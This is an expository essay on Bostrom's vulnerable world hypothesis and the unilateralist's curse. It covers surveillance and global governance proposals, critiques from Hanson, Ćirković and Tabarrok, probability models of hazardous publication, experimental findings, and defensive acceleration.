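Bostrom revises the original urn metaphor, in which one hand reaches in and each ball's color is a complete surprise. He pictures a crowd of prospectors jostling to reach in, hoping for gold, glory and citations. The balls have textures that give clues to their colors, and elastic bands connect some of them, so pulling out one drags others along. The urn is also long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others.

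As in the discovery model, the number of people searching mainly affects when somebody draws a black ball, if the urn contains one. The date matters if societies are becoming better at handling dangerous inventions. Scientists sometimes say that if they do not develop a technology, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work could not change the date of an invention would be wasting time and money, and that even a month's delay could be valuable if the technology were dangerous in every month before a defence arrived.

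Since the balls have textures, the crowd can also choose among them. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they can still change the order. Differential technological development is the practice of making such choices, and Bostrom thinks some are fairly obvious. He argues that researchers should not work on biological weapons or on cheaper ways of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bombs. They should do more to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

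Bostrom directs this advice at researchers, funders and legislators who care about the long term. Nielsen objects that altruism alone is a weak basis for safety. Much of the benefit of a protective technology goes to people who never pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, but acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to align markets with differential development. Bostrom also points out that changing the order of inventions cannot help for long if destructive technology keeps its advantage over defensive technology even when both are fully mature.

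### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since secrets leak and other people can make the same discovery. Existing laws mostly protect military and intelligence secrets rather than control scientific ideas in general. If one journal rejects a paper as too dangerous, the author can send it to another or put it on a personal website. Bostrom admits the record may be biased, because the public would never hear of a successfully suppressed discovery.

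Bostrom's other partial remedies fail in particular cases. Restricting materials is useless if they are already widely available. The threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction. Caution by one laboratory or state does little if a less careful rival goes ahead. Stopping technological development would require almost all inventive activity in the world to cease, which he considers both unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself.

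That leaves the two weaknesses in the default condition. To stabilise a type-1 vulnerability, the police would have to intercept nearly everyone who began preparing an attack. Suppose each of the residual's 8,000 members makes one attempt, and a single success would devastate civilization. To have a 90% chance of stopping every attempt, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000. False alarms would also be a problem. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about eight million people, or a thousand for every member of the residual.

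Bostrom illustrates the surveillance this might require with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which he calls a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. Software analyses what the wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the person or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

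Surveillance within a country does not help with a type-2a vulnerability, because the state is the likely attacker. Bostrom's solution is global governance strong enough to stop every state from using the technology destructively. Some type-1 dangers would also need global governance, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. In a type-2b case, such as extreme global warming, a global institution would have to make every state do its part, but police would seldom need to stop individuals in advance.

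Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to take such measures if they waited for a specific danger to appear. Both superpowers knew about the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger could explain a destructive use of a published result within days. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this might make tyranny more likely, because a future government could switch it on.

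Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with inventions that make mass destruction easy would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the invention exists. Critics sometimes read his argument as a simple call for mass surveillance. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that Bostrom calls surveillance necessary only if somebody discovers a biological black ball with which one malicious person could kill billions. Bostrom's claim does depend on the danger, but it is somewhat broader than the commenter suggests.

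Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and does not conclude that governments should build such a system. He writes that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He lists several dangers, including despots who become impossible to overthrow, people who grow afraid to be unconventional, and a world government that a harmful ideology could capture permanently. But he says almost nothing about how large these dangers are, because he considers them well known, so his paper cannot show that these measures would be safer than the vulnerability.

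### Whether destruction is getting easier

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is steadily giving individuals and small groups more power to do harm, a claim that often accompanies Bostrom's argument. He has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the unilateralist's curse, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong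 trend in the damage that small actors could do.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual increase in the power of individuals, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would be a sudden exception. William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his experience of ordinary explosives did not apply to fission.

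The atomic bomb also supports part of Hanson's argument, because only a state could build one. It is a precedent for a sudden rise in destructive power, but not for power that anybody can use. Sandberg's index likewise supports fears about powerful states more than fears about individuals.

### Whether more control would make the world safer

Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks policy based on very unlikely disasters may go wrong in the same way. Some extreme scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that existing institutions may handle extreme scenarios especially badly. Because Bostrom looked for new benefits of strong governance, Hanson thinks somebody should look equally hard for new dangers. He does not oppose governance as such, and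 suggests that the priority should be to improve it so that societies can get its benefits without the drawbacks.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group it is supposed to control. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of this group, and he names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a Chinese astrophysics student, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and eventually invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian, totalitarianism creates more people who want to destroy civilization, and governments respond with more surveillance.

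His main illustration is a novel. He cites historians and philosophers on the nihilism of totalitarian movements but offers no measurement of how many people such regimes radicalise to this degree. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits how much the vicious circle could matter. If everyone can use the technology, doubling a residual of 8,000 raises the risk by only about 8%, for the same reason that halving it lowers the risk so little, but if few people have the means, doubling the residual nearly doubles the risk. Surveillance could therefore do more harm by radicalising laboratory staff, for example, than by radicalising people with no access to the technology.

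Ćirković also asks why governments should wait for black balls to come out of the urn. He proposes mapping the possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. He compares this to a good mechanic, who does not know every part of a car but has a reliable picture of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. He answers the objection that nobody could map anything so complex by saying that people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

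A mechanic's knowledge comes from cars that have already broken down, and nobody has comparable experience of black balls. The map could also be an information hazard, because it would show an attacker which technologies to pursue. Ćirković presents both of his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and he accepts that something like the Panopticon might turn out to be necessary.

### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

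Nielsen writes that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense. It covers all possible future technologies, which are too many to examine. Their danger also depends on which other technologies exist. For example, fire is much less of a threat to a city that has fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. If somebody invented a cheap device that destroyed the world, this would prove that such devices were possible, but not that civilization had been almost certain to reach one. Peaceful progress would not refute the hypothesis either, because a technology that destroys civilization might still be undiscovered.

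An untestable claim can still be more or less plausible. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a large fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The example illustrates how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

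Nielsen argues that a disaster could be easy to cause even if it has never happened by chance, because nature has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people can direct their search. Humanity's survival so far can also be misleading. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom wrote in 2005, points out that people could be alive today even if some cosmic process usually destroyed planets like the Earth every 10,000 years. They would have been extremely lucky, but they could not tell this from their own survival, since anyone able to look at the record must have survived.

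That argument is much weaker for devastation as Bostrom defines it. An event that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of any such event is evidence that the inventions made so far are not black balls. It is weaker evidence about future inventions. Suppose every new invention has the same unknown chance of being black, and every value of this chance seemed equally likely at the start. After n harmless inventions, the probability that the next n will all be harmless is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half when n is large.

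The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone with good reason to think black balls are extremely rare would get a much higher figure, and someone who thought more powerful technologies were more likely to be black balls would get a lower one. Bostrom thinks the available evidence does not justify any confidence that the hypothesis is false. The calculation supports this view, but it does not justify confidence that the hypothesis is true either.

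## The unilateralist's curse: many people who can each release a finding

The apocalyptic residual consists of people who want destruction, but someone who means well can also release a hazardous finding. In the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered groups in which any member can take some step alone. The members all care only about the common good but disagree about whether the step would do good or harm. If each follows their own judgment, somebody will take harmful steps too often, which is the unilateralist's curse. The final version, published online in January 2016, has the same model and remedies but some different examples.

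For example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The published version adds the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors credit those conversations with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists were doing similar experiments, so the project might well have begun without him.

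### The model

Suppose N people can each publish a finding. Publishing it has a true value V*, which is positive if it would benefit the world and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate is V* plus an independent random error, and each person publishes if their estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, a person stays silent as long as their error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N people stay silent with probability F(−V*) raised to the power N, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

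P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A V* of −1 therefore means a harm about as large as a typical error, and a V* of −2 means a harm twice as large.

| People who can publish | Chance of publication if V* = −1 | Chance of publication if V* = −2 | Average error of the most optimistic person |
|---|---|---|---|
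| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 1.87 |

One person working alone would wrongly publish the milder finding about one time in six. With twenty people, publication is almost certain, even though each is as careful and accurate as the person working alone. Nobody in the model is biased, since overestimates are as common as underestimates, but the group's action depends entirely on its highest estimate. The average of twenty estimates would typically be wrong by about 0.2, while the highest is too optimistic by nearly 1.9.

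The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose an item is worth $100 to every bidder, and their estimates of its value have a standard deviation of $10. The highest of five estimates will be about $112 on average, and the highest of twenty about $119. If bidders offer what they think the item is worth, the winner usually pays too much.

Having more deciders makes any finding more likely to be released, including a useful one. If V* is +1, a single person would publish 84% of the time, and at least one of five would publish more than 99.9% of the time. The higher chance of release does damage only when the finding should have stayed private.

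Letting each person block publication reverses the bias instead of removing it. Suppose a journal has five reviewers and publishes only if all of them approve. A finding with a V* of +1 then has only a 42% chance of being published. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who want to serve the common good and can act alone should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts (or blocks action) too often. They describe several ways to achieve this.

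The most obvious remedy is for people to share what they know. If five people averaged their estimates and published only when the average was positive, the chance of releasing a finding with a V* of −1 would fall from 58% to about 1%. But people may not know who else has made the discovery, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Discussing a hazardous finding can also spread the secret, as Szilard's warnings do in Bostrom's story.

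A person can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their offers to what the item would probably be worth if everyone else had valued it less than they did. Similarly, a scientist's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have probably all judged the finding to be harmful, and the scientist should take their judgment into account. In practice, this means publishing only when one's estimate of the finding's net benefit is well above zero.

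Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero the threshold should be if everyone uses the same one. They assume that, before anyone examines the finding, V* is equally likely to be positive or negative and has the same spread as the errors. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of publishing a finding with a V* of −1 from 50% to 9%. A finding with a V* of +1 would still be published 94% of the time.

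The right threshold depends on how many findings in a field are harmful. Where nearly all are useful, people should set a lower threshold. They also need a rough idea of how many others could publish, and the others need to be cautious too. If only one of the four adopts the threshold of 1 while the others publish whenever their estimates are positive, the chance of harmful publication falls only from 50% to 42%.

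Since few people could do such calculations, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest rules of deference, under which people keep their own opinions but let somebody else, or the group, decide ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the group's bias, though the group would be left with that person's mistakes. A more practical rule is to follow existing laws and customs, such as the procedures that scientific journals introduced in the early 2000s to screen papers for possible misuse. People could also hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can publish only if they expect that a majority would be in favor.

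The next table applies these remedies to five people with the same normal errors. The third row uses a threshold of about 1.13, which is the best for a group of five.

| Rule | Chance of publication if V* = −1 | Chance of publication if V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the higher threshold | 8% | 95% |
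| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share information and use the average | 1% | 99% |

Voting works nearly as well as full sharing and needs no calculation, but only if the losing side accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, since it gives up nothing. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

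It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act may vote, the result may favor action, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Everyone affected by the decision could vote instead, but outsiders cannot judge a secret finding unless someone reveals it to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, in an endnote, that those who know the finding could imagine what outsiders would choose if they understood it. This protects the secret, but it relies on those who know it to predict honestly what people unlike themselves would think.

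### Whether rational people escape the curse

The figures in the first table depend on people ignoring what their own position implies. The *Social Epistemology* paper states this condition, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* bases an objection on it, drawing on a 1998 analysis by Feddersen and Pesendorfer.

In a simple example, fifteen scientists can each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each has a private impression of it that is correct 75% of the time. If they all publish whenever their impression is favourable, a bad paper comes out 99% of the time. But a scientist who has a favourable impression and knows that the others follow this rule should not publish. The decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which means that their impressions were all unfavourable. The odds are then about 1.6 million to one that the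 paper is bad. Rational people would therefore not all follow this rule.

Silence from everyone is not a stable outcome either. If nobody ever published, a scientist could infer nothing from the silence of the other fourteen, and one with a favourable impression would again have reason to publish. In the stable outcome where all fifteen behave alike, each publishes with a probability of about 15% after a favourable impression and never after an unfavourable one. A bad paper then appears 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. With an unlimited number of scientists, these figures would be 42% and 19%, so the chance of a harmful release no longer approaches certainty.

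This is a large improvement, but the fifteen scientists are still wrong 30% of the time on average, while one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. Voting would work far better, because a majority of fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Rational caution works better in the version with thresholds, where people can tell strong evidence from weak and wait for strong evidence. Scientists with only a yes-or-no impression cannot do this, and choosing at random is a poor substitute.

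Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse without communicating, and they used a similar example with red and green lights to explain why the best strategy can involve chance. They doubted that real people would reason this way, which experiments could partly test.

### How people behave in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied groups whose members share a goal but have different information about whether an event would further it, and in which any member can "impose" the event on everyone. The eight main experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Joshua Lewis, who led the work, is a different person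 from Gregory Lewis, who wrote about hazards in biotechnology and asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether one team's synthesis of a virus related to smallpox was a case of the curse.

*Unilateralist*, a computer simulation by Baldava from July 2025, reconstructs one of these games. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everyone gets whatever is in B. Each player receives a private clue that points to one of the boxes and is told the probability that the clue is correct, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Players have to decide how high this probability must be before they act on the clue. The group size can vary, and the prize can be one cent or one dollar.

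By the same reasoning as before, a lone player should open box B on any clue that points to it. Two players should each require a clue of at least 67%, three players 74% and forty players 96%. If forty players used the threshold for three, they would open box B 94% of the time when the prize was in box A. With the right threshold for forty, they would do so about 6% of the time, and would still find the prize in box B 96% of the time when it was there.

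Lewis and colleagues found that people often impose an event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. This tendency alone would produce the curse. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose events too often. Aversion to responsibility reduces the excess when only a few people can impose the event and they know the stakes are high.

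This is partly encouraging for hazardous findings, because a small team that understands how dangerous its discovery is may rightly hesitate to release it, even if its reasons are not the right ones. But someone who is one of hundreds of holders has less reason to feel solely responsible, even though they have more reason to be cautious. However, the professionals answered hypothetical questions, and the public played for small prizes. Neither group had a real scientist's incentive to publish first, which presumably makes it harder to stay silent. Real scientists also risk their reputations, which could make them either more or less willing to publish.

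### When people share the same errors

The curse is weaker than the model predicts if people make the same mistakes. Twenty scientists who trained in the same department and trust the same adviser do not make twenty independent estimates, so it is less likely that at least one will be far too optimistic. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of twenty people publishes a finding with a V* of −1 falls from 97% to about 65%. For five people, it falls from 58% to about 41%.

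Shared errors also make voting less reliable. In the same group of five, they raise the chance that a majority approves the harmful finding from 3% to about 11%. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% take their opinions on some topic from one guru. The guru's view appears to have overwhelming support, but the 90% contribute only one independent opinion. The remaining 10% might have reached the opposite conclusion independently, and would then deserve more weight than their share of the population.

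The commenter's advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is much like the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues, could be hard to follow. A community that discourages its members from acting alone may also discourage them from disagreeing, and they need to disagree for their vote to be informative. Secrecy about a hazardous finding makes this worse, because the few people who know about it usually work together and hear the same arguments.

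### Where institutions already manage the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that individuals often need to correct for it, because societies have met similar problems before and developed institutions that limit the damage. Many cities could afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one of them would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries usually handle such matters through long negotiations, in which they also exchange information about costs and benefits.

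Sometimes it is useful for individuals to be too optimistic. Armstrong describes a researcher who uses a computer to identify a promising malaria drug, but also sees signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later tests will catch such dangers and stop a bad drug before it reaches patients. Most new companies are likewise poor bets for their founders, but a market economy needs people to start them.

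He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Institutions learn from common problems and have little experience of extreme ones. For example, when critics questioned experiments that made influenza viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and general arguments for pursuing knowledge, both of which had developed for ordinary science. Governments in the 1920s could not stop manufacturers from putting lead in petrol, so the designers of leaded petrol should have been far more careful than designers today. He also argues that a company able to give a new product to a huge number of people at once should not rely on its own first judgment of the benefits.

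Whether others can stop a harmful decision later probably matters more than how new the technology is. A drug has to pass through many hands before it can hurt anyone, while a hazardous finding may need only one person to put it online, after which nobody can withdraw it. Armstrong's argument therefore supports leaving most research decisions to ordinary institutions but treating the release of some findings as an exception. But where building the dangerous thing still takes years, governments can still intervene after publication.

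### What lone dissenters have achieved

The most serious difficulty for the principle of conformity is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, people who defied their contemporaries often produced what now counts as important progress. In their working paper, they call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun.

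*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* puts much more weight on this record. It lists people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, whose advice that doctors disinfect their hands met strong resistance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. Dissenters already face ridicule, lost funding, lawsuits and sometimes prison, and people generally want to agree with their friends. On this view, a general rule favoring conformity would add another obstacle to progress.

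Several of the examples do not fit the model. The essay also names Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Their opponents disagreed with them about aims, not just about the consequences. One commenter argues that the same may apply to Galileo, because the Church had different values from his. The principle of conformity applies to people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, so these cases are weak evidence about scientists who disagree over whether to publish.

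Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget many who did harm. They also offer two replies that apply even if the historical record is as good as it looks. First, the curse may have offset an opposite bias. If scholars were once far too obedient to authority, anything that made them more willing to act alone could have been useful.

Suppose social pressure already leads each of four people to publish only when their estimate exceeds 1, which is the best threshold for a group of that size. If they then followed the principle without noticing that pressure and raised the threshold to 2, the chance of releasing a finding with a V* of −1 would fall from 9% to under 1%. But the chance of releasing one with a V* of +1 would fall from 94% to 50%. People therefore need to know how much pressure to conform already exists before they add more.

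The second reply, which appears only in the working paper, is that people who acted alone may simply have been lucky, as a gambler can win an unwise bet. Thousands of such wins would be strange if the bets were separate, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that history may amount to one very large bet on science and innovation, in which many people took part. If that bet was foolish, its success is no reason to make it again. This is possible but very hard to test, because nobody can compare our history with others.

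The replies lead to different advice. If past success was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was correcting for too much obedience, they should adopt it only where that obedience has since disappeared. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have disappeared in science, which now gives prizes for originality and for being first. The incentives to publish support this view, but the essay's list of penalties for dissent suggests that whether it holds depends largely on the subject.

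The disagreement is narrower for hazardous findings than for science in general. Even *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes an exception for weapons technology, where it says the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The claim about well-meaning people is doubtful. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

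### Helping the powerful to keep secrets

Conformity can also help the wrong people cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves whenever he likes. But bosses who sincerely believed that they served the common good would stay together if they followed the principle of conformity. The working paper has a separate section on this danger, which the published version omits.

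Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the documents presumably thought that a leak would do more harm than good, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to know what the documents said. This avoids the unwelcome conclusion that Ellsberg should have kept quiet, but it gives would-be leakers a good deal of freedom, because they can often get the result they want by choosing whom to include in the imagined vote.

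The secret laboratory described earlier has the same problem. Only its director may release the dangerous finding, but fifty people know it. If each of them acted on their own estimate, someone would almost certainly leak a finding with a V* of −1. If the threat of prison deterred everyone whose estimate was below 2, the chance of a leak would fall to about 6%. The threat would hardly suppress useful disclosures if people's errors were independent, because someone would almost certainly still release information with a V* of +1. But a government can choose staff for their loyalty, and loyal staff may all undervalue a disclosure that would embarrass it, in which case the laboratory could keep its abuses secret as effectively as its dangerous discoveries.

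## The case for open, plural and fast research

Many opponents of restricting research fear that a government able to hide dangerous discoveries could also hide its abuses. They would leave research open to everyone and let it move quickly. They also argue that the same research produces both dangerous and protective knowledge, so a society that does less of it stays exposed to the threats it already faces.

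Maxwell Tabarrok makes both arguments in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom. By Enlightenment values he means political liberty, technological progress and the belief that liberty promotes progress. He names the physicist David Deutsch among their supporters. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. On that view, slowing the growth of knowledge prolongs every evil that people don't yet know how to remove.

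### Antidotes from the same search

Tabarrok accepts, for the sake of argument, that the urn contains black balls, but he adds that some inventions make others less dangerous. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better masks or engineered improvements to the immune system. If nuclear bombs became easy to make, people could construct stronger buildings or live further apart. Even an unrelated invention could help by making society rich enough to afford protection. If every black ball has an antidote, people are in danger only when they draw the black ball first.

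Tabarrok thinks the antidotes almost certainly exist, because he estimates there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. He does not derive this figure, and even a huge number of harmless inventions might not include one that counters a particular danger. An accident like the one in Bostrom's strange matter example would also leave nobody alive to use an antidote.

He argues that it is safer for many people to draw at once, because they may draw a black ball and its antidote together. Suppose an urn holds a hundred balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people empty it at random. If they draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out before or with the black ball 55% of the time, and if they draw fifty at a time, 75%. The gain is small unless people draw a large share of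 the balls at once. The argument also leaves out the time it takes to deploy defences.

Faster research can also shorten the time between a dangerous discovery and the defense against it. If the black ball would arrive in year 10 and the antidote in year 30, doubling the pace brings them forward to years 5 and 15, so the gap falls from twenty years to ten. Tabarrok gives the example of a technology that lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere. This technology would be less of a threat to humanity once people lived on many planets.

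Tabarrok doubts that governments could do better by choosing which technologies to develop. The distant effects of research are very hard to predict. For example, work on making vaccines cheaply may also make pathogens easier to produce. A broad restriction could hold back an antidote along with the danger. The people most likely to obey a rule may also be the least dangerous. If governments banned using lasers to enrich uranium, he expects companies making fuel for power stations would comply, while states such as North Korea would not.

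He does not object to scientists avoiding work that looks dangerous, but he wants many people to make such choices separately, so that others can make up for one person's mistake. This is a good argument about what to study, since somebody else may take up a neglected subject. It is much weaker for releasing a hazardous finding, where the unilateralist's curse applies and nobody can undo the most optimistic person's mistake.

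Doubts about steering technology are much older than this debate. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technology was contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age, and that people would have to adapt as they went along. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites his view but argues that if AI were about to transform society, even a few years in which protective work moved ahead of dangerous work could be valuable.

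### Who would enforce the restrictions

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population. Tabarrok points out that the human actions that came closest to it were the work of states. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's.

He argues that a world government with Bostrom's surveillance system would have reasons to commit similar crimes. It could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power, so its rulers could justify crushing dissent. They would also have a motive to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new elites who demand political influence. And they would want weapons that nobody else had, so their own researchers would look for black balls while the police stopped everyone else from developing defenses.

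Governments also fail at much easier tasks. Most subsidise cars and fossil fuels despite the environmental harm, and Tabarrok attributes such policies to small groups that gain a lot while everyone else shares the cost. Groups like these would compete to control any body that could block other people's research.

These are good reasons to distrust a permanent global surveillance state, but they are weaker objections to narrower controls. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that international policing of a few outstanding dangers might work without the overreach he fears.

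Nielsen suggests looking for a surveillance system that detects preparations for a catastrophe while guaranteeing people's existing freedoms. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet technology companies have done much less harm with such information than he would have predicted in 2000. He also thinks surveillance organisations could improve a lot, because most have had little outside oversight or competition. But he offers no design, and Apple has no power to imprison anyone, so its record is weak evidence about what a police force would do with the same information.

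### The Friendly World Hypothesis and d/acc

Anyone who wants research to stay open forever is relying on the world being fairly safe to explore. Nielsen calls this assumption the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are "extremely unlikely" to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they remain in the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly, but not exactly, the opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Nielsen treats the two as ends of a range. Someone in the middle might think black balls exist but people will probably find defences in time.

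Nielsen once held this view. He thinks it was a sensible default while people lacked the technology for even medium-scale destruction, but that the past hundred years are reason to consider that it may be wrong. He sees it as a fundamental question whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. Governments could hardly control such recipes. Some people instinctively think they are possible and some think they aren't. Others don't want to discuss the question, and Nielsen complains that they are in effect choosing the friendly view without having to argue for it.

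The danger of a technology depends partly on the defences against it, so better defences could make a vulnerable world safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, with this aim in 2023. It is a middle view in which people keep developing technology quickly but give priority to technology that protects them.

Nielsen sees considerable overlap between d/acc and Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin puts more emphasis on the unsolved problem of aligning market incentives with safety, and he is helping to develop new financial instruments to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

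### Whether more searchers add to the risk or bring it forward

If more people search, they will discover new technologies sooner. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run depends on the kind of risk. People incur transition risk once for each new technology they reach, and state risk for every year they spend in a dangerous condition, such as a world in which rival states have nuclear weapons.

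Suppose a thousand balls remain in the urn, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin when somebody draws it. The chance that at least one causes ruin is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. That chance is the same whether the draws take ten years or a thousand, so extra searchers bring the danger forward without increasing it.

If existing dangers also add a background risk of 0.1% a year until people have drawn the last ball, the total risk is 18% if the draws take a century and 10% if they take a decade, because the faster pace avoids ninety years of exposure. Ten times as many searchers might duplicate each other's work and draw only about three times as fast, in which case the draws would take 32 years and the total risk would be 12%.

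| Time taken by the thousand draws | Total risk if speed does not affect the danger of a draw | Total risk if faster drawing makes each draw more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 67% | 64% |
| 200 years | 26% | 22% |
| 100 years | 18% | 18% |
| 50 years | 14% | 22% |
| 10 years | 10% | 64% |

In the last column, the danger of each draw is proportional to the number of draws per year, which could happen if safety reviewers can properly examine only a limited number of experiments each year. Each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin at the century pace and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the decade pace. The century schedule is then the safest of these schedules, and the ten-year and thousand-year schedules are equally dangerous.

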